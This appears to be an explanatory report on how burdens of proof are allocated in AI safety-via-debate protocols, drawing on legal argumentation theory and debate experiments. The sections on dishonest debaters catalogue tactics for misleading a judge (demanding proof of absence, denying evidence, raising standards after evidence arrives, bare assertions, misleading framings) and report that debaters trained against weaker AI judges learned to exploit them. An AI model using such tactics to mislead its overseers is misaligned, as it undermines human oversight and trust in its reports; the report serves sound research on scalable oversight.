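# Burden of proof in AI debate protocols

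## What a burden of proof is in a debate between AI systems

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and developers use the judge's verdict to train the two systems. A burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and the claim fails if the party with that duty does not meet it. Courts assign this burden explicitly, but researchers who design AI debates seldom mention it. Their judges still repeatedly face claims that neither debater has settled, and a judge can hardly handle such a claim without counting it against one of the debaters.

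### The debate and its parts

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers cases where they cannot, because an answer's flaw is too subtle for a person to notice. A second system might point out the flaw, but its criticism could also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The argument continues until it reaches something a person can judge.

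In the game Irving and colleagues propose, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can skip the argument and take the answer. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, but they also prove that, for idealised debaters, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions this way than by checking answers alone.

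"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place, because the debate is decided by the last point that the other side can't answer.

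In that game the agents choose their own answers. Several later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that the experimenters can count how often the judge picks correctly. Most of these experiments only prompt models to debate, without training them, but *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished learning from the judge's verdicts.

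Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also tested what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with a setup they called consultancy. In consultancy, one expert argues to the judge alone, with an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The judge asks questions and decides when to stop. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a single knowledgeable model talks to a person who cannot check it.

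In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compared debate with consultancy, in 448 sessions of each on claims about COVID-19, and again found more accurate judgments after debate. Michael and colleagues explain part of the difference in terms of a burden, a word this literature rarely uses. With no opponent, they write, the burden of drawing out evidence for the truth lies fully on the judge. In a debate, the opponent draws out much of that evidence.

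### Production, persuasion and refutation

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, describe burdens of proof as a way of dividing responsibilities between the parties to an argument. A party that has the burden on a claim fails to establish the claim unless it supplies the kind of argument or evidence the burden requires. According to Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, the burden also sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other reasonably.

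Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a burden of production, which is the duty to put forward some evidence before a claim needs an answer, and a burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the judge by the end, against all counterarguments. The two can fall on different parties. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, give the example of self-defence in a murder trial. The prosecution cannot anticipate every excuse, so the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence, such as a witness who saw the victim draw a knife. The prosecution then has to persuade the court that there was no self-defence, and the accused is acquitted if reasonable doubt remains on the point. If the accused produces no evidence, they lose the point as a matter of law and the jury never considers it.

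The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be. For the burden of persuasion, it is the balance of probabilities in a civil case and proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. The standard for the burden of production is much lower, perhaps evidence over which reasonable minds could disagree. A debate judge who must pick the likelier of two answers applies something close to the civil standard, even if the instructions don't mention one.

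A party also has a tactical burden when it estimates that it would lose if the proceedings stopped now. Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, reduce these burdens to three questions about a disputed point: who loses if nobody offers evidence for it, who loses in the end if the evidence is balanced, and who would probably lose if this stage were the last. The answer to the last question can change with every new piece of evidence, while the burdens of production and persuasion stay where the law put them. When people say a burden has "shifted", they often mean the tactical one.

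Calegari and Sartor use a formal model of argument to show how the allocation of the burden can decide a case. In their first example, a woman has shot a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. In the second, a patient has suffered harm, and it is uncertain whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. Without any burdens of persuasion, the model leaves every argument undecided, apart from the undisputed facts. Adding the legal burdens settles both cases against the party that bears the burden. The prosecution must persuade the court that there was no self-defence, so the woman is acquitted. Under Italian law the doctor must persuade the court that she was not negligent, so she is liable. A burden of persuasion always sets a default verdict, which is what a judge decides about a claim when neither side has settled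 it.

AI debate also needs a name for the duty to answer an opponent's claim or else concede it, and this report uses "burden of refutation". Civil courts have a version of this duty, which Prakken and Sartor call the burden of contesting. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not contest, even if nobody offered evidence for it. Prakken and Sartor also describe a burden of argument in Dutch procedure, under which the judge cannot accept a plaintiff's main claim if it comes with no argument. So Dutch procedure can require a judge to accept one unsupported, uncontested statement and reject another, depending on what kind of statement each is.

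Theorists of argument have built such rules into games in which a player may claim something, ask why, give a reason, concede or retract. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews several of them. In a game that Mackenzie published in 1979, silence implies consent, so a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it. In Prakken's own framework, a move stands as long as it has no reply, and a claim falls if the opponent asks why and gets no reason. A player therefore has no duty to argue for a claim until the opponent challenges it, and asking "why" is enough to create that duty.

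The analogy with law has limits. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes that scholars disagree about how far legal burdens carry over to everyday argument or competitive debate. The reasons for choosing a burden also differ. Walton traces the heavy burden on criminal prosecutors to the view that convicting an innocent person is a worse injustice than letting a guilty one go. In AI debate, the debaters learn from the verdicts, so a rule about who loses unsettled claims also affects which habits of argument the training rewards.

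### Where the rules of a debate place a burden

A debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what the debaters may say and how the judge decides. Any protocol places a burden on someone at four points, even if its designers don't think of it that way.

A debate protocol can require debaters to support an assertion immediately, require support only when the opponent asks for it, or not require it at all. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, a speech could be up to 750 characters long, and up to 250 of those could be certified quotations from the story under discussion, which the judge had not read. Debaters did not have to quote, so they could make an unsupported assertion and leave the opponent or the judge to object.

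Some protocols use recursion, which means narrowing a debate to one disputed part of an argument and deciding the whole on that part. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The other, Bob, picks one to contest. Alice splits that one in turn, and they continue until a human judge decides the last piece directly. Alice has to support only the sub-claims Bob picks, and the rest stand without the judge examining them. In effect, this puts a burden on Bob, though the paper does not call it one. The protocol lightens that burden by letting Bob win outright if he shows that Alice's split is too sensitive, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims would overturn the claim she split.

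In the holiday debate, the passport objection rules out Bali unless Bob answers it. The effect a bare "why?" should have is less clear. If it counts as an objection, as in Prakken's framework, a player can delay losing by asking why of every premise, and then of every premise the opponent offers in support. Prakken mentions a remedy that lets a third party reverse the burden, so that the challenger has to supply the argument. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, argue that whether a burden has shifted can itself be disputed, and they extend the rules of a dialogue game to cover such disputes. If an AI debate has no rule for these disputes, the judge has to settle them.

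A dispute may also still be open when the debate ends. The judge can then count the claim as true, count it as false, or decline to rule. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a protocol that returns no answer to questions where one of its assumptions fails. A judge who reports probabilities can also give both answers equal probability. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. At 70 to 30 the scores are about −0.5 and −1.7. At 50 to 50 both debaters score −1, so an undecided judge penalises them equally.

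Finally, the last speaker can make claims that nobody can answer. If the judge counts unanswered claims as accepted, the last speaker does not have to defend them. Michael and colleagues addressed this by letting the judge decide when to stop, so that no debater could know which speech would go unanswered. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), both sides wrote each round simultaneously, because earlier work had found that a judge can favour whoever speaks second.

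The bias can also favor the first speaker. In the experiments of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, over 369 judgments. Perhaps first impressions outweighed the benefit of an unanswered last word. Speaking order can change verdicts substantially, and a designer cannot assume which side it favors without measuring it.

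### A step that nobody disputes

Suppose the question is whether a 30-tonne lorry can safely cross an old bridge. The two debaters, Ada and Ben, have read the engineering file, but the judge has not. Ada argues that the lorry can cross safely and Ben argues that it cannot.

Ada opens by arguing that the girders can carry 40 tonnes and that the deck is at least as strong as the girders. Ben objects that the 40-tonne figure is older than the last corrosion survey. Ada quotes the survey, which confirms the figure. Ben repeats his objection about corrosion without adding anything new, and the debate ends. Neither has said anything more about the deck.

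The judge is satisfied about the girders, but Ada gave no evidence that the deck is strong enough, and Ben did not refute her claim that it is. If the judge accepts steps that nobody has answered, the judge concludes that the lorry can cross, and Ada wins. If the judge rejects steps that nobody has proved, Ada's argument is incomplete, and a judge who must choose one of the two answers will choose Ben's. The transcript is the same in both cases, so only the judge's default determines who wins.

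Either default can lead to the wrong answer. If the file rates the deck at 25 tonnes, accepting the unanswered step puts the lorry on a deck that cannot hold it, because Ben, who had the right answer, attacked the wrong step. If the rating is 45 tonnes, rejecting the unproved step defeats a debater who was right and could have shown it with one more quotation.

Ben proved nothing about the deck either. Walton distinguishes a dispute, where each side has a thesis to prove and the burden is equal, from a one-sided difference of opinion, where one party only raises doubts and the other bears the whole burden. Ben's thesis was that the lorry cannot safely cross. If the judge holds both debaters to the same burden, neither has met it and neither should win. The verdict for Ben makes sense only if the judge treats him as merely raising doubts.

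Suppose the debate is the same, except that Ben adds in his last speech that Ada has not shown the deck to be strong enough, without giving any reason to think it weak. The remark makes no difference to a judge who rejects unproved steps, because the step had already failed. For a judge who accepts unanswered steps, the ruling depends on whether Ben's remark counts as an answer. If it does, Ada needs one more turn to quote the deck's rating from the file, and she does not get one if Ben speaks last.

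## How a dishonest debater moves the burden onto an honest one

In the bridge debate, Ben's closing remark about the deck took one sentence, but answering it would have taken Ada another turn and a quotation. A dishonest debater can deliberately exploit that difference in effort. A debater can shift the burden of proof just by talking as if the opponent already had it, and this works if the judge accepts it.

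A dishonest debater can shift the burden of proof onto an honest one in at least five ways. They can demand proof that something is absent, deny that any evidence exists for the opponent's answer, or ask for stronger evidence once the opponent has supplied some. They can also assert something without support and challenge the opponent to disprove it, or make the opponent respond to their framing of the question so that the dishonest debater never has to defend an answer. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks et al., 2025) includes a "burden of proof shift" among ten debating styles into which it pushes small language models by altering their internal activations. A speaker using this style treats their own claim as the default and demands definitive proof from anyone who disagrees.

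Michael and colleagues published the most detailed evidence, transcripts in which people and GPT-4, a 2023 model, argue about science fiction stories. They picked some to illustrate a point and sampled others at random. A single transcript can show how a move works, but it is weak evidence of how often the move wins.

### Proving that something is absent

In that New York University experiment, the judge's screen highlighted certified quotations as verbatim. Debaters could include at most 250 characters of these quotations per turn, from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. They could also type out more of the story as ordinary text, but the judge had no assurance that it was genuine.

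If the right answer depends on the story never mentioning something, the dishonest debater can demand that the honest one prove it. Only quoting the whole story would prove it completely. For a 27,700-character story, that takes 111 turns at 250 certified characters a turn, or 56 turns for a consultant, who gets 500. If the story does mention the thing, the other side can show it with one quotation.

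Such a proof was slow, and the scoring gave judges no reason to wait for it. Judges earned points on the same logarithmic scale as debaters, but lost 0.05 each time they extended the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who is certain and right scores 0 and one who stops at 50% scores −1, so going from complete ignorance to certainty is worth at most 20 extra rounds. By then one debater could have quoted 5,250 characters, or 19% of an average story. A judge who sat through all 111 turns would finish at about −5.5, even with the right answer. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

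One honest consultant tried to quote a whole story, "The Desert and the Stars". The question was whether the highest authority held by any woman on the planet Flamme was servant or farmer. The consultant was defending "servant", so they had to show that no woman in the story farms. They offered to paste the entire story over five rounds, and the judge agreed. They then discovered that it was 6,500 words long, not 6,500 characters as they had thought. At the consultant's limit of 1,500 characters a turn, pasting it would have taken about 19 turns, and most of the text would have been uncertified. The consultant instead quoted the two passages that mention farming. The judge put 98% on the right answer but remarked that, for all they knew, key evidence could have been left out.

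GPT-4 did worse as an honest consultant on "Out of the Iron Womb!" The question was why a murderer wanted to kill the hero, and the right answer was that readers never find out. The judge asked for evidence disproving the other answer, that the murderer was a business rival. GPT-4 replied that the story mentions no rivalry, and it could have done little more without quoting the whole story. The judge put 99% on the wrong answer, partly because GPT-4 had never disproved it. The judge created this impossible burden unprompted, with nobody dishonest in the session, but a dishonest opponent could have created it just by suggesting it.

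Denying that evidence exists is also a claim about absence, and it takes only a few words. This is risky in a debate, because the opponent can refute it with one quotation, but a consultant has no opponent. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions for their participants, and one tip for dishonest consultants was to answer requests for opposing evidence by saying that the text had none. Another was to act cooperative, especially if the judge started to wonder why anyone had offered the other answer.

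### The "Cool War" question

Michael and colleagues published one question in all four of their conditions (debate and consultancy, each with people and with GPT-4). It is about "The Cool War," a story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, has to swap places with an American colonel in Stockholm. The question is why Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents along the way. The right answer, A, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. The wrong answer, B, is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

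An obvious quotation supports B. Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The evidence for A comes later and has to be pieced together. Pashkov pockets an invoice in the Cubans' room and leaves it in a stolen car. He later hears that the Cubans have been arrested and blame "a fat little Russian" for framing them.

In the debate between people, the honest debater opened with the arrest and the framing. The judge wrongly thought this evidence left out the arms and moved to 70% for B. The honest debater protested that B had "literally provided no direct ev linking the Cubans to the Americans". That was at best an exaggeration, since B's opening speech had quoted the line about a disturbance close to the United States. The honest side was therefore denying evidence the judge had already seen. The protest probably had little effect. The judge reread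 the speeches, admitted the mistake about the arms, moved to 60% for A and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater replied with a quote of about 107 characters in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car. The judge moved to 99% for A, noting that B had not contested any of A's evidence.

In the AI debate, the honest debater mentioned the invoice in its first speech but did not quote it. The dishonest debater replied that the text gives "no explicit evidence of the Cubans being used merely as scapegoats". This reply denies the claim and also raises the standard for proving it. Demanding "explicit" evidence rules out anything the judge would have to infer, and stories rarely spell out motives. The word "merely" raises the standard further, because the honest debater would have to prove a negative, that Pashkov had no other motive for using the Cubans.

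Before either debater spoke, the judge put A at 60%, on a hunch that it sounded more like a government tactic. The judge then stayed at 50% through six rounds. In the fourth, the honest debater finally quoted a line about the discovery of the invoice. The dishonest debater quoted the same line in its next speech as evidence for B, arguing that the framing added to the trouble for Americans. Neither debater quoted the passage where Pashkov plants the invoice, or the one where the Cubans complain about the Russian. After seven rounds the judge wrote "circular at this point" and gave A 65%, so the honest debater won, but the judge's confidence in A was only five points higher than before the debate.

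The dishonest human consultant, arguing for B with no opponent, did better. When the judge asked what someone would cite in favour of A, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called A a "tough sell", and reached the limit on certified quotations partway through the sentence about the arrest. Fewer than fifty words later in the story, the Cubans claim that a Russian framed them. The judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story, then the last 500, then for evidence of Pashkov's real intentions, but never for the rest of that passage. After eleven speeches the judge gave 60% to the wrong answer, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something. The consultant could offer a harmless piece of evidence for A instead of claiming that there was none.

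### Raising the standard after the evidence arrives

A debater can also accept that the opponent has evidence but insist that it is the wrong kind. In a debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the question was what gave a woman named Starre the right to claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted Starre explaining that, by common law, asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them, which was almost word for word the answer they were defending. The dishonest debater had claimed, without a relevant quotation, that Starre's grandfather had bought the asteroid. They responded to the honest debater's quotation by saying that Starre was lying and complaining that neither the narration nor any other character backed her up.

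The honest debater now needed a second witness, though the dishonest debater still had none. This judge rejected the double standard, asked for evidence of the lie and of the purchase, decided that the dishonest debater had supplied neither, and ended up 99% confident in the right answer.

The same kind of demand accompanied a win for the dishonest side in a debate about "Stalemate in Space". The question was whether Perat, an enemy officer, trusted a woman called Evelyn because she had fooled him, or manipulated her because he had seen into her true consciousness. The first answer was right, and the honest debater's opening speech quoted a line saying that Perat had accepted her "at her own face value". After the judge complained that neither side had proved its answer, the dishonest debater said in the last round that the honest one "still has the burden of proving" that Perat trusted Evelyn.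 The honest debater made no such claim about its opponent. The judge then gave the wrong answer a probability of 99%.

The win should not be attributed to the announcement, though. Michael and colleagues attribute the loss to a lie by the honest debater, who invented a second woman to explain a killing that Evelyn had carried out. The dishonest debater exposed the lie, and the judge's closing comment was about the missing evidence for the second woman.

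### Assertions that the opponent has to disprove

The debater who made the claim about the grandfather's purchase gave no support for it, called it "abundantly clear", and left the honest debater to argue against it. How well this works depends on how the judge treats unanswered claims.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives a set of rules that require debaters to address every major opposing argument and count any they drop as conceded. Under such a rule, an assertion takes less space to make than to answer. If the rule had applied in the New York University experiment, a dishonest debater could have fit ten bare assertions of 75 characters each into one 750-character turn. The quotation about asteroids and common law takes about 85 characters. An honest debater who needed a similar quotation to answer each assertion could have answered two per turn. Answering all ten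 would have taken five turns, and the judge would probably have stopped long before that.

The same rules partly remedy this by requiring every argument to include an explicit reason why it is true. If the judge enforces that requirement first, the ten assertions fail before anyone has to answer them. If the judge only checks which arguments got a reply, eight of them stand after the opponent's next turn. Michael and colleagues gave GPT-4 looser instructions, which let debaters ignore objections and left opponents no remedy except to keep raising them.

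Begging the question, which means assuming what one has to prove, is closely related to the bare assertion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* included it among seven fallacies that an AI model wrote into one side of some debates about detective stories. Other debates in the study used jargon, extra length or repeated first impressions. Across all four kinds of manipulation, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, whether or not it was right. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so their effect is uncertain. The study also kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one AI judge, which may make the effect look larger than it would be for fallacies in general.

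Noticing the manipulation seems to help, but only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. The study gave the models specific tricks to use and didn't test whether they would learn them in training. An experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests they might. Debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it, even though the training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning. Whether debaters would learn to shift the burden of proof in this way is an open question.

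### Making the opponent answer a framework

A debater can avoid defending an answer by deciding what the debate is about. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions before judges who did not know the subject. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether a certain claim would still hold if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what the question meant, and added a new question. The honest debater then had two questions to deal with, and their own question was still unanswered.

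Barnes and colleagues also saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true. For the ice cube, a dishonest debater might say that the cube takes up more room than the water it melts into, and that the bubble makes the difference bigger, so the level must fall. Both claims about the cube are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because part of the cube sits above the surface. The cube displaces its own weight in water, so the level stays the same when it melts. An honest debater who looks for a false statement about the cube won't find one. They have to explain a different way of seeing the problem, and the judge may hear that as changing the subject.

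Barnes and colleagues thought that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they had built one of their own. Fact-checking does not remove the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can require every report to be locally accurate without constraining what else the transcript conveys, so a debater can choose how the judge interprets truthful evidence, even if the verdict is correct. In the New York University experiment, the two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, partly so that the first speaker could not frame the question for both.

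Barnes and colleagues added a form of cross-examination to counter evasive answers. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the reply. The copies can't coordinate, so a dishonest debater has to settle the details of an argument in advance or risk contradicting themselves. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it gives the judge almost nothing extra to read. It should work well against a debater who pretends not to understand, but less well against a misleading framework, because a debater can consistently describe a wrong way of seeing the problem.

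### When is a demand for evidence fair?

The wording of a demand for evidence doesn't show whether the debater making it is honest. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo" the honest debater correctly said that there was no evidence of the grandfather's purchase. The honest debater in "The Cool War" said nearly the same thing about B, but was wrong. GPT-4, as an honest consultant for the story "Hagerty's Enzymes", told the judge that nothing in the story supported the other answer. The judge accepted this, adding "if you can lie then its all over". Instructions can encourage honest and dishonest debaters to sound alike. A prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* told debaters to point out when the opponent made claims without verified evidence, and to put winning before "absolute honesty".

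A judge could instead ask how hard it would be to meet the demand. By this test, a demand is fair when the other side could easily show the evidence if it existed. Similar reasoning underlies the law on self-defence.

The test works well in several of these cases. If the story said that Starre's grandfather had bought the asteroid, one quotation would show it, so it is fair to demand that quotation, and the failure to produce one should count. It is unfair to demand proof that no woman on Flamme farms, because the proof would require the whole story, but it is fair to ask the other side to name one woman who does. In the AI debate about "The Cool War", it was fair to ask for evidence that Pashkov used the Cubans as scapegoats, but not for evidence that they were merely scapegoats. A dishonest debater can also make a fair demand, but an honest opponent can simply meet it.

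One weakness of the fair-demand test is that it covers only how easily a debater could show the evidence, not how likely the evidence is to exist. If a claim is true, let *e* be the chance that the story contains a passage stating it, and *s* the chance that the debater finds and quotes that passage if it exists. The chance that the debater quotes nothing is then 1 − *es*. If the claim is false, assume that there is no such passage, so the debater certainly quotes nothing. An unmet demand therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − *es*. With *e* and *s* both at 0.9, the probability of a claim that started at 50% falls to 16%. With *e* at 0.2 and *s* still at 0.9, it falls only to 45%.

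The dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" took advantage of this gap. If the narrator had confirmed Starre's account of the law, the honest debater could have shown it in one quotation, so the demand passes the test. But narrators seldom confirm what characters say, so the lack of confirmation meant very little. The gap was probably wide throughout the experiment, because Michael and colleagues chose questions that took more than a sentence or two of context to answer. On such questions, a debater with the right answer will often be unable to meet a demand for one explicit quotation.

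The judge also has to know what evidence is easy to provide, and the debaters know that far better than the judge does. In a debate about the story "Stalemate in Space", the dishonest debater said that Evelyn had shot her father under Perat's influence, but that the scene was "too detailed to use as evidence". A judge who hasn't read the story can't easily tell whether that is a real problem or an excuse. The judge in this debate noticed that the debater was having trouble with evidence but still ruled for them.

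The test also assumes that the other side can and will show its evidence. In the AI debate about "The Cool War", the honest debater never used the passage where Pashkov plants the invoice, though it would have taken up less than half of one turn's quotation allowance. A judge who applied the test strictly would have counted this omission against the right answer. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might not miss the passage, but a stronger dishonest debater might also have a better reply to it. In consultancy, the assumption fails completely when the consultant is dishonest, because the only one who could easily show the evidence for the other answer has an incentive to hide it.

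The test also doesn't help much against a debater who controls the framework. Each question about the ice cube may be relevant and easy to answer, but an honest debater who answers them all can still run out of turns before explaining why the cube's volume is the wrong thing to look at.

Asking an opponent to point out the mistake in a physics argument can be a larger request than it sounds, because some wrong arguments are so long that neither debater can find the faulty step. In a debate about a story, someone who has read the text knows roughly how long a reply would take, but physics debates have no fixed text from which to judge this.

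## The view that a claim stands until it is refuted

In much of the theoretical work on AI debate, the judge accepts a claim unless the opponent shows it to be wrong. On this view, Ben should lose the bridge debate. He had read the engineering file and the judge had not, so his silence about the deck is the judge's best evidence about it.

### Why one disputed point can be enough

Irving and colleagues start from the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and use it to shrink an argument until a judge can check what is left. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are up to 2^40 (about a trillion). Alice states a total and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too. Bob picks the half he says is miscounted, Alice splits it in the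 same way, and after forty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and the answer decides the debate.

The judge never checks the halves Bob didn't pick, although they contain every number in the range but one. The verdict is still reliable if Bob plays well. If Alice gives a false total, she also has to give a false count for some half at every level, and Bob can follow the false counts down to one number. She therefore does best by giving the right total at the start. In effect, Alice has a burden of production at each level, because she has to supply counts that add up, and Bob has a burden of refutation. He also has to choose one half each time, and if he picks one that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it all the way down and he loses.

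Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to work out which questions this method can settle. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can settle the questions in the class P, which are those such a program can answer. A judge who checks one agent's answer can settle those in NP, where a correct answer is quick to check even if it is hard to find. If a second agent can reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has an opening statement that wins against every reply from Bob. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict.

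Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, and simulating a deterministic physical process for an exponential number of steps. The proof is two lines long, because a textbook theorem describes PSPACE in terms of such formulas. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since real debaters will not play optimally and real judges are not programs.

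Irving and colleagues also let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters are penalized for every argument they leave unanswered. Under the one-flaw rule, ten false assertions in one turn give the honest debater ten chances to win. Irving and colleagues suspect that some judges will find this unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the other debater has shown that a weaker one was misleading. They make an exception for arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence. In those arguments, debaters would have to say how confident they are in each piece, and an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the other debater had overstated its strength.

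In one game Irving and colleagues propose, silence counts as an admission. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each can reveal one pixel during the whole game. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he has admitted that she is right. Irving and colleagues played this informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, as long as the players knew how to play. Treating silence as an admission is unusually safe in this game because both players see the whole photograph and a refutation takes one move.

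A judge who puts no trust in undisputed claims can't settle questions that are too big to check in full. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) imagines a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to rule on the sum of a long list. The debaters keep halving the list, so the judge sees a few sums that are easy to check and several that are not. A judge who discounts the uncheckable ones can't work out the total, even if both debaters have behaved perfectly. This is probably the strongest argument for letting a claim stand until it is refuted.

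### What each side has to compute

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest Alice has to know the exact number of primes in any half that Bob might pick, which could take exponential work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem directly would take, and still has the advantage over a liar with unlimited computing power.

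The protocols are for tasks with a step-by-step procedure, which can be in ordinary language and includes some steps that need a human judgement. One example in the paper is drafting a contract, where a person would have to approve each passage. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The table shows the resources needed for a procedure of T steps, where *l* is the length of a question put to a person. The log T factors come from keeping track of positions in a long record.

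| Party | Task | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Honest proposer | Carry out the procedure once and write down every step | About T log T |
| Honest critic | Carry out the procedure once and find a step where the proposer's record is wrong | About T log T |
| Judge | Read the disputed step and whatever it depends on | About *l* log T, with at most one human judgement |

The critic, Bob, may have to do as much work as the proposer, Alice, because finding the step where she went wrong can require redoing the whole task. His work doesn't grow with the liar's resources, though, so a more powerful liar can't overwhelm him.

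Because people don't always agree, some steps may have uncertain outcomes, and Alice could also cheat by picking a convenient outcome each time. Each step would look plausible even if the whole sequence was very improbable, so Bob would have no false step to name. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem but left it open. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome and then draws the outcome using two random numbers, one from each debater, so that neither controls the result. Bob can halt the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

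In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob stops the debate at this claim, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

An honest Alice with the right answer wins at least 60% of these debates, and a dishonest one wins at most 40%, so developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result. If the win rate is exactly 60%, about 130 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1%. Alice could also change the answer by misstating thousands of probabilities so slightly that Bob cannot catch any single error. The proof therefore assumes that the procedure is robust, meaning that if no human answer's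 probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability changes by less than Kδ for some number K.

The number of human judgements then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, it is still about 20 million, because the raters' share has to match Alice's figure to within about 0.17 percentage points. These constants are probably far from the best possible, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, so the theorem is a better guide to how the number of judgements grows than to how large it is.

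Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate after training, without any people in it. Users would trust Alice's output unless Bob pointed out a flaw. Bob's burden of refutation would then be the user's only protection.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of the transcript a judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one. For a calculation with 2^20 operations, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the operation Bob pointed to, one is Alice's result there, and two are the inputs to that operation. If the operation checks out, Alice wins, unless Bob pointed to her final result and it contradicts her own answer. Bob therefore loses if he objects to a sound step or accepts a false answer.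 They prove that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

### Claims, objections and concessions

Barnes and colleagues wrote rules for debates on subjects such as physics, where arguments are made in ordinary language rather than as a list of elementary operations. They did so after finding that free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. In every round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The debaters write their arguments at the same time, each using two to four short claims, and then both can object to any part of the other's argument. Each argument can be at most 250 characters long, and a debater's objections in a round can total at most 250 characters.

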